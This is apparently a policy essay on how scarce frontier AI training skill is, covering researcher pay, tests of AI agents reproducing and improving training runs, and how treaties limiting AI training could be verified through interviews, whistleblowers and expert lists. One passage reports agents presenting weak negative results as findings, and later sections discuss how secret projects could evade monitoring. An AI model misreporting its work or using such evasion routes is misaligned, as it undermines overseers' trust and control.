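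One recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. Forbes' *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake* suggests that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide can build frontier systems at scale.

But these estimates may reflect the number of jobs more than the number of people able to do them. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Two hundred people divided among a dozen companies would be about 17 at each, which is close to another recruiter's estimate that 10 to 20 people at each large company earn over 10 million yuan. Many more people may be able to learn to lead a large run if they are given the chips.

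### Paying for a rival's secrets

A company may hire someone to learn what a competitor has kept secret. 华尔街见闻 calls this buying "recipes" and describes a possible example. Cheng Yean, a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot and worked on training Kimi K3 for agentic coding, which was one of Z.ai's strengths. Demand for such secrets could explain high pay even if the researchers have no skill that is hard to put into words.

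Secrets explain the moves from Ai2 much less well. Microsoft could have downloaded Olmo 3's data, code and checkpoints, and the public record already included many of the team's mistakes. Microsoft must have wanted something else, such as the researchers' judgment, their experience of working together or the time it would save. The moves are some of the best evidence that even a very full record doesn't replace the people who wrote it. They are still consistent with other engineers being able to learn from the record, since hiring a team that already works well is quicker than training a new one.

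A company that wanted only one secret would also have little reason to offer a four-year contract, since candidates sometimes reveal their team's methods in job interviews. 华尔街见闻 describes these interviews as the most common channel for technical leaks. Longer contracts make more sense if the company expects the recruit to keep producing good ideas.

Lawsuits show that companies fear departing employees will take confidential files and source code. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving Waymo. Uber settled the case with shares worth about $245 million. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it.

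These suits concern information that people can copy. They are a poor guide to the value of experience, because the law generally lets employees take their general skills to a new job, and California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements. They also understate how many secrets employees take with them, since a memorized number leaves no trace on a computer.

### Small improvements and very large budgets

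High pay can also make sense if one researcher is only slightly better than the next. Suppose a company spends $145 billion a year on chips, data centers and other capital projects, which is roughly the top of Meta's planned range for 2026. Deitke's reported package would pay for itself if his work made that spending more productive by

$62.5 million / $145 billion ≈ 0.04%

This bar is too low, because much of the equipment serves users or advertisers. If only a tenth of it supports model training and research, the necessary gain is about 0.4%, which is still small. The Instella team's method, which is public, made training 12.7% faster. A similar speedup across OpenAI's estimated $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024 would have saved about 11%, or $560 million, which is nine times Deitke's average annual pay.

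The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this pattern in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). In some markets, several mediocre performers can't replace an excellent one, and a performer can serve a much larger audience with little extra effort. A singer, for example, puts the same work into a recording whether a thousand people or a million buy it. The best performers can therefore serve most of the market, so slightly more talent can bring a much higher income.

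Training research fits this description well. Inventing a better optimizer takes about the same effort whether the company runs it on 100 chips or 100,000. Suppose one researcher can cut costs by 5.0% and another by 4.9%:

value of the difference = 0.1% × annual spending

The better researcher is worth an extra $1,000 to a company that spends $1 million a year and an extra $145 million to one that spends $145 billion. The economist Robert H. Frank gives a similar example from executive pay. If a slightly better chief executive raises a company's $10 billion profit by 3%, the company gains $300 million and can easily afford to pay that person $100 million.

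The history of AI salaries also fits Rosen's explanation. Top pay had reached about $500,000 by 2017 and passed $700,000 around 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Two years later, some packages averaged tens of millions of dollars a year. If companies were mainly paying for knowledge missing from the public record, pay should have fallen, because that record grew enormously over this period. Spending on compute grew much faster than the record did, which made every small improvement more valuable.

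Rosen's argument still requires some difference in ability that a company can't make up by reading reports, but a huge salary doesn't show that the difference is large. In the example above, the second researcher could train nearly the same model at a slightly higher cost. Inspectors who tracked only the best-paid people would miss this researcher, who matters just as much to an agreement that limits training.

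### Attracting recruits and weakening competitors

Part of the pay may be for a recruit's reputation. A former head of recruitment at Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a star attracts other talented people and gives a company credibility, though she warned against collecting "a trophy case of researchers". Investors also respond to reputation. Forbes reported that Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at about $32 billion in 2025, although it had not released a commercial product.

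Reputation explains the pay packages of well-known leaders better than it explains Tencent's hiring of roughly 30 people from ByteDance, few of whom are famous outside the industry. 凤凰网's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), which carries a report by Tech Planet, says they were valuable mainly for filling gaps in Tencent's vision systems and training engineering. A company hiring for those jobs probably wants working knowledge, whether secret or learned from experience.

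Companies also hire to hurt their competitors. An employee of a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that the company had identified a rival's ten most important people and was trying to hire all of them. If any refused, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors. The company would gain no staff that way, so its only benefit would be the rival's loss. 宁 argues that the highest salaries depend on how much the employer would lose if a competitor hired the person.

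This tactic works only if the rival can't easily replace its staff, so even if it explains the high pay, the skill must be somewhat scarce. ByteDance tries to limit the damage by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas. One of its employees claims that losing a whole team would cause little disruption. If that is true, one large company can hire enough skilled people to staff a second team, even though the skill is scarce enough that companies compete for it.

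### How pay changes with role and time

If the scarce skill were keeping large runs going, the engineers who diagnose failures should earn nearly as much as research leaders, but the published pay figures don't separate the two groups well. The nine-figure packages mostly went to leaders and prominent researchers, and ordinary model researchers in China earn perhaps a fortieth as much as the highest-paid people there. This pattern fits Rosen's theory better than it fits a severe shortage of everyone who can help train a model.

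Less senior researchers are also somewhat scarce. A researcher at a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept had doubled in a year, from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million. Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what they averaged in a month two years earlier. Companies that pay beginners this much evidently expect them to become useful, and the shortage may ease as they gain experience.

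OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The average includes managers and operational staff, so it reflects the company's rising value and its fear of losing employees as well as any skill in training models.

How quickly a recruit's value falls could help show whether it came from secrets or lasting skill. Knowledge of a competitor's current recipe loses value within months, while good judgment should last for years. Deitke could reportedly receive up to 40% of his package in the first year. This might mean that Meta expected his value to fall, but companies also use early payments to persuade people to join.

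Andrej Karpathy's move is more informative. He left OpenAI in February 2024 and joined Anthropic's pre-training research team in May 2026, so anything confidential he remembered from OpenAI was more than two years old. Anthropic must have valued his general ability or reputation. A better test would compare the pay of less famous people who had been away from the leading labs for different lengths of time.

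### What the recruited teams produced

Meta's recruits delivered models fairly quickly. In April 2026, about ten months after forming the laboratory, Meta released Muse Spark, which Axios described as the first AI model under Wang. In September it announced a family of open models and an assistant, also under the Muse name. Albergotti reports that Tulloch delayed leaving until that launch.

The Muse models are weak evidence about novices, because Meta already had experienced staff, a very large supply of chips and the software it had used for Llama. They also don't isolate the effect of the new recruits, because Wang's team had more computing power than earlier Llama teams and could learn from reports that other developers had published since. Measuring the recruits' contribution would require comparing Muse with a model that Meta's previous staff had trained at the same time on the same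 budget.

In 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba. According to 华尔街见闻, he quickly helped the company make a breakthrough in multimodal models, which became the basis of its successful video model, Seedance. The outlet credits him with knowledge gained through experience, but he might also have brought details that Alibaba kept secret, and ByteDance had large teams and budgets.

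The researchers who left Meta may be more revealing than those who joined. Pang left before Muse Spark came out and Yu left before the September launch, yet Meta released both sets of models. Their colleagues either already knew what the two knew, had learned it from them, or could manage without it. At least within a large and experienced laboratory, skill that seems worth $100 million or more to an employer can spread beyond the person hired for it.

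## Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

AI agents may be able to supply the skill that companies pay so much for. An AI agent is a language model that operates software, so it can read a codebase, start a training run, watch the logs and change the code. If agents could debug, tune and supervise a large run, a newcomer with enough chips might need little more than the public reports and code and a subscription to an agent. In tests, agents already do most of the engineering. But the tests are far smaller than a real training run, and agents do worst when nobody has defined success in advance.

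### Repeating known improvements

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is an early controlled test of whether agents can use a written record. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code for every record-setting run.

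In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next. Some agents also received hints, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in plain language or a short paper. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut a run from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it would score 50%.

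Zhao and colleagues ran four models 6,840 times, for about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering 46% with all three hints. It recovered 40% to 43% with pseudocode alone and 12% to 25% with the short paper alone, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. Pseudocode had no such clear advantage for the other three models.

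In another experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Small shortcomings in its earlier code evidently made each later step harder, which would matter a lot in a long project.

These results are for models from early 2025, and newer models do much better on related tests. OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, graded on 8,316 items that the papers' authors helped define. The best agent in the original test scored 21.0% and did not outperform the machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the papers. The LLM Stats leaderboard for *PaperBench* now lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The increase is only a rough sign of progress, because Kimi K2.5 is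 the only model listed there and the two scores may come from different test conditions.

Reproduction is much easier for agents when they have the original code and data. On CORE-Bench, which provides both, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Agents should therefore help outsiders most with fully open models, and less with models whose developers publish only a report.

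### Improving training code

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

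Anthropic produced these figures itself and warns against reading them as real-world training speedups, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The test runs on ordinary processors rather than a cluster of GPUs, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The figures are therefore better evidence that models have improved than that the models could speed up a mature codebase such as Megatron-LM.

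The speedrun is a harder test, because people have already removed the obvious waste. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records up to March 2026, by which time the run took 1.43 minutes. Four credited an agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate improvements, but most recent human records were similar, and four cases are too few for a firm comparison. One agent discovered that the compiled program was silently ignoring a setting, a fault that human contestants had missed for months. A newcomer using public code could inherit an outdated or ignored default without noticing.

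Prime Intellect, the company that helped Arcee with Trinity Large, then gave agents far more computing time on the contest's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents completed about 10,000 runs over two weeks and lowered the count to 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. The agents had some human help. Bakouch (2026) recalls in *the era of (auto) research* that people had overtaken the agents shortly before publication, so the team restarted the agents with the latest human records.

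For its next experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access and ran 18 models on the same problem, with eight H200 chips per run. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

| Model | Weights | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2,920 | 53.6% |
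| Kimi K3 | Open | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3,150 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3,205 | 12.3% |

No agent invented a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. This would be a serious weakness in a company trying to lead the field, but a newcomer mainly needs someone who knows the published methods and can make them work.

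Nearly all the models found similar ideas. The best models differed in how they ran experiments, a kind of judgment people usually attribute to experience. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of the random variation between experiments. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and these runs did better than most.

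The exact ranking is less reliable than these observations. Results varied a lot between attempts, and for most models the company continued only the most promising one. Kimi K3's score also depended on the agent software. It scored best in Prime Intellect's own software but closed only 45.8% of the gap in Moonshot's.

### Research without a fixed score

In all of these tests, the agent can use a numerical score to track its progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. To write a paper on each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for GPUs and full access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper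 as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

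AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and in dozens of rounds of review they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A competent engineer reading those reviews might have stopped or redirected the project, even without expertise in the subject. A person and an agent together may therefore do better than this test of agents alone suggests.

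The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

A newcomer who follows a published recipe doesn't need to do original research, but the habits that led to the rejections could still ruin a training run. An agent that rarely abandons a failing approach, misjudges its remaining time and forgets explicit instructions could waste weeks on a large cluster.

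Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgment. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A novice would therefore find it hard to tell which suggestions to follow.

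### What agents do in open training projects

Some developers now write training software with agents in mind. PithTrain, a system from Carnegie Mellon University for training mixture-of-experts models, has about 11,000 lines of code, while the core of a typical production system has more than 150,000. MLC (2026), the project behind PithTrain, reports that it trains models about as fast as production systems do.

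The developers tested the same agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on PithTrain, Megatron-LM and TorchTitan. The agent had to answer questions about the code, start and measure training runs, and add new model designs from research papers. It completed every task on all three systems, but the effort varied. Adding a design called DynMoE took 76 turns (rounds of reading, editing or running code) on PithTrain and nearly 200 on each of the others. On this evidence, a newcomer's agent can already navigate the large public codebases. The tasks were short, though, and none used more than about 95 minutes of GPU time. Getting code to run is also easier than getting it to run efficiently on thousands of chips, which even Ai2's engineers had trouble doing.

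PithTrain also comes with "skills", short guides that an agent opens when it needs them. MLC says they cover things one can't learn from reading code, such as how to launch a run on several GPUs and what a healthy loss curve looks like. Engineers used to pass on much of this knowledge in person without writing it down. Developers now have a reason to record it, because their own agents work better with it. The skills reduced the number of turns by about 70% on the tasks they cover.

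Marin has published many such guides. In one, *Babysit Job*, an agent watches a training job, checks the logs about every ten minutes and restarts the job if it fails. The agent may fix small bugs, such as a misspelled name or a missing import. It must report harder problems to a person, including running out of memory, failures in distributed training and anything with an unclear cause. If the same error returns after one attempted fix, the agent must stop and ask.

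Other guides cover small test runs, code review and research projects that last several sessions. The guide for research projects, Marin's *run-research*, requires the agent to keep a logbook. The general rules in a public copy of the repository forbid agents to restart a cluster without permission, because Marin has to pay for mistakes. They also forbid one expensive way of moving files between regions unless the user promises to write the grant applications to pay for it.

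People remain responsible for what agents produce. Marin accepts outside contributions made with agents, but contributors must confirm that a change is correct and be able to explain why it matters. It rejects work that an agent produced in one attempt, because its own agents could produce the same work.

The guides show how Marin divides the work, but not how well the agents perform or how much they did on the 535B run. Marin reserves for people the problems that experienced engineers are most valuable for, perhaps partly out of caution about costs. At Anthropic, Claude has handled at least one problem of this kind. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would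 normally take two to three days. But this is a single success that the company chose to publish, and Claude could reproduce the crash as often as it needed to.

### From short tasks to a months-long run

A large training run offers few such chances to repeat a failure. In Prime Intellect's two-week experiment, the agents' 10,000 runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 each. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second (an assumed speed), an average run took

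1.4 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Pre-training K2-Horizon's flagship took about a million times as much. An agent can't try thousands of versions of a run that size, and some faults, such as Trinity Large's collapsing experts, don't appear in smaller models. A fault may also take days to show up in the loss, and by then several changes could be responsible.

METR (2026) raises a related doubt in a July note, saying it is plausible that agents can solve many textbook problems in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. In Anthropic's research on supervision, agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

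Companies report using agents to train real models. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this claim does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models. Even if the claim is accurate, the agent worked among experts who could check its decisions.

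Agents could help a follower more than these doubts suggest. A follower can stay close to a tested design, as Marin did, and use extra compute to restart when something goes wrong. Its agent could search every public log for a similar failure in minutes, and the logs of K2-Horizon, OPT-175B and Marin record many failures. Marin asks people who describe a problem in its records to write for readers who have experience building language models, and an agent could explain those records to readers who lack that experience. An agent could also watch a run all night, which would have helped Marin when one person was looking after its 32B model.

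None of these tests measured how much an agent helps a beginner. To find out, researchers could run the novice test proposed earlier with two groups of engineers and let only one group use agents. The run would have to be large enough to develop faults that the engineers could not reproduce cheaply. If the group with agents reached the target and the other didn't, agents would have made up for at least some of the engineers' missing experience. If both failed at the same kind of decision, newcomers would still need people who had made such decisions before.

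### Who controls the best agents

The strongest agent in Prime Intellect's second experiment came from Anthropic, one of the companies whose skill outsiders are trying to match. Newcomers who rely on such an agent would depend on a competitor for their skill. That competitor can withdraw access or train the agent to refuse certain work, and it may also use a better model internally before selling it.

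For now, this kind of help is cheap and widely available. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, each of the main agents used less than $1,500 of model time over six days, which is little compared with an experienced researcher's pay.

Open-weight agents are weaker, but a newcomer can keep a copy of the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 privately, and a team with a cluster large enough to train a near-frontier model would already have that hardware.

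## What this means for agreements monitored through people

Countries that agree to limit AI training will want to verify that the others comply, and some proposals do this partly through the people who train models. A list of experts is useful only if few people have the skill. Interviews and whistleblower programmes work better when a violation requires many people, because hundreds of people are less likely than ten to keep a secret. Published recipes and AI agents therefore weaken expert lists more than they weaken interviews.

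### What the proposals assume

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three use the chips or devices attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Countries could introduce these three at short notice because they need no new technology. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, and would regularly meet inspectors in person.

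Baker and colleagues assume that a large project typically involves hundreds of people. They count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to the first Gemini models, without the people who built and maintained the data centers. A simple formula shows why the number matters:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of people who know about a violation and p is the chance that any one of them reports it. If p is 1%, a group of 287 has a 94% chance of producing a report. For a group of 13, the number who worked on Arcee's models every day, the chance is 12%. The formula treats each person's decision as independent, but a government could lower p for everyone by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

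In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect governments to do that when national security is at stake. They consider a programme in which staff regularly travel to a neutral place and each reveal as little as a yes or no, but a government could still hide the violation from everyone in the programme. They conclude that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret state projects. Their argument doesn't depend on how many people have the skill. A country can open a known team to inspection but can hardly prove that no other team exists. They would rather account for chips than for everyone who might have relevant knowledge.

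The most direct form of tracking appears in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighboring fields, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a version with commentary. It leaves out whereabouts and adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families. They think there are few enough top researchers to track a significant fraction of them, and give these estimates:

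| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, would trust with the compute for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

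Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the contributors to six models, which gave 2,708, and then allowing for companies that publish no such lists. None of the six was a fully open model. The figure also leaves out people who could do these jobs but don't have one. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers. Which number a monitor should use depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

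### Repeating a published recipe

Under *Article IV* of the draft treaty, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over all the training code. By the 6ND estimate, a repeat of Olmo 3 32B would slightly exceed the limit, and a repeat of K2-Horizon's flagship would use twice the allowed compute. A repeat of Soofi S would be legal if the developer reported it.

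Open records add more people at this level than at any other. The Soofi consortium trained a good model that it hadn't designed, and AI agents can already navigate the main public codebases. Nobody could keep a useful list of all the engineers who might do the same with a cluster and some time. Repeating a training run is not very dangerous in itself, since anyone can download the finished model, but it gives a team practice for something larger.

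A monitor would do better to look for clusters and then talk to the people who install the chips, maintain the cooling or rent out the computers. They don't need to understand training to report an undeclared project. The draft treaty would place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Repeating Soofi S's training on 16 H100s at 35% utilization would take almost three years, so a team that wanted to finish sooner would have to use more chips and involve more people.

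### Reaching near-frontier capability

To monitor who could train a near-frontier model, inspectors would need to know who has managed large runs. Many of these people work for the leading companies, but others work for followers such as Arcee or fully open developers such as the Institute of Foundation Models, and some have left the field's best-known employers. Open records have helped experienced engineers join this group. Before 2025, a list of people able to train a 400B model would probably have left out Arcee's staff, who then mostly customized other developers' models. No published test shows that the records have helped beginners join it.

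An expert list would therefore be incomplete, and a government planning a secret project could recruit from outside it. But the project would still need a team, and even Arcee's small staff depended on two other companies and the data center's operators. Anyone involved in the project could answer an inspector's questions or report a violation, whether or not they were famous.

This protection weakens as teams shrink. On most days, one person kept Marin 32B running, and agents can now take over some of that work. Baker and colleagues expect automation to make checks through people less effective, but think projects may still need human leaders and data center staff. A monitor could therefore include suppliers and maintenance workers in interviews and whistleblower programmes from the start.

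A successful halt would also make existing records more useful to violators. If progress stopped, K2-Horizon's recipe would stop falling further behind the frontier, and more people would have time to learn from it. Skills might fade without practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about bomb designers, but engineers could still practice on the smaller runs that the treaty allows.

Unpublished recipes could be a bigger problem. Magic claims to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixth of the treaty's limit. If the claim is right and the model fits on 16 H100s, those chips could train it in about 11 months at the same 35% utilization. The developer would be breaking the reporting rule, but few people would have to know about the training run. Employees who know recipes like this one are worth tracking even if they work for a small company.

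### Advancing the frontier

Tracking experts makes the most sense for an agreement that tries to stop the development of new methods, because fewer people can invent methods than can copy them. Open training reports and codebases give the people who can invent methods a better starting point, but probably don't add many people to that group.

Chip monitoring is also less effective here. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty's monitoring begins at twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. Interviews and whistleblowers might be the only way to learn of such work early, although a project this small may have only a few members.

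Researchers still have to test their ideas at a larger scale, because many that work in small models fail in big ones. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for previously unknown methods. Public codebases would make this easier, since they provide a record of which methods were already known and when.

Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most researchers, and guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any of the people an agreement would monitor.

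### What limits on publication could achieve

The draft treaty would restrict publication as well as research. Article VIII would bar countries from publishing, teaching, funding or hosting banned research. The ban covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, which Article II defines to include data curation, parallelism strategies, optimizers and reinforcement learning algorithms. Most fully open reports contain all of these. Even Arcee's formula for balancing experts might count as restricted. The version by Scher and colleagues is narrower and covers only methods that would significantly advance models toward superintelligence, greatly reduce the compute needed, or help developers evade monitoring.

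Limits of this kind could slow the spread of methods that are still private. Scher writes that if the leading companies neither published nor leaked anything, others could learn only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. The limits would probably have the most effect in post-training, where good tasks and graders are scarce, and on any recipe as efficient as Magic claims its own is. But Scher admits that secret methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect.

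No rule can recall the copies people have already made of Olmo 3's and K2-Horizon's data, code and logs, DeepSeek's reports, the main training codebases, and open-weight models strong enough to write training data for other models. If future publication were banned, a competent team would still have everything that the Soofi consortium and Arcee had.

Researchers disagree about whether such limits are needed. Scher argues that a cap on compute can't last without them, because better methods would let developers do more with the same number of operations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes restrictions on algorithmic research as helpful but possibly unnecessary for delaying dangerous AI by decades. The answer depends on how quickly people can improve training when they can no longer test ideas at full scale. Magic's experience suggests that they would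 progress much more slowly.

If researchers stopped publishing, outside scrutiny and safety research would suffer. Outsiders would find it harder to check for leaked test questions, trace a model's behavior to particular texts, or correct published methods as they did with DeepSeek's DualPipe. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring to suppress legitimate research. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. Without new publications, inspectors would find it harder to learn who was working on what.

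Reviewing papers before publication would be less drastic than a ban. Scher proposes this for high-risk organizations and researchers, with automated checks to save time. But reviewers would have to judge which details matter, and a detail that looks routine, such as a default setting, can decide whether a training run succeeds.

### Published information under US law

American export rules restrict what some researchers may tell each other. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations generally exempts unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and share without restriction. A company might therefore need a license to explain a controlled method to a foreign colleague, but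 not to discuss the same method once someone has lawfully published it. These rules give the government little control over fully open releases.

The government would need another legal basis to stop publication. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the rule has gone almost unchallenged since then. The rule covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI.

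Rules on individual access could also disrupt a lot of permitted work. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures cited by Just Security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the order on 30 June.
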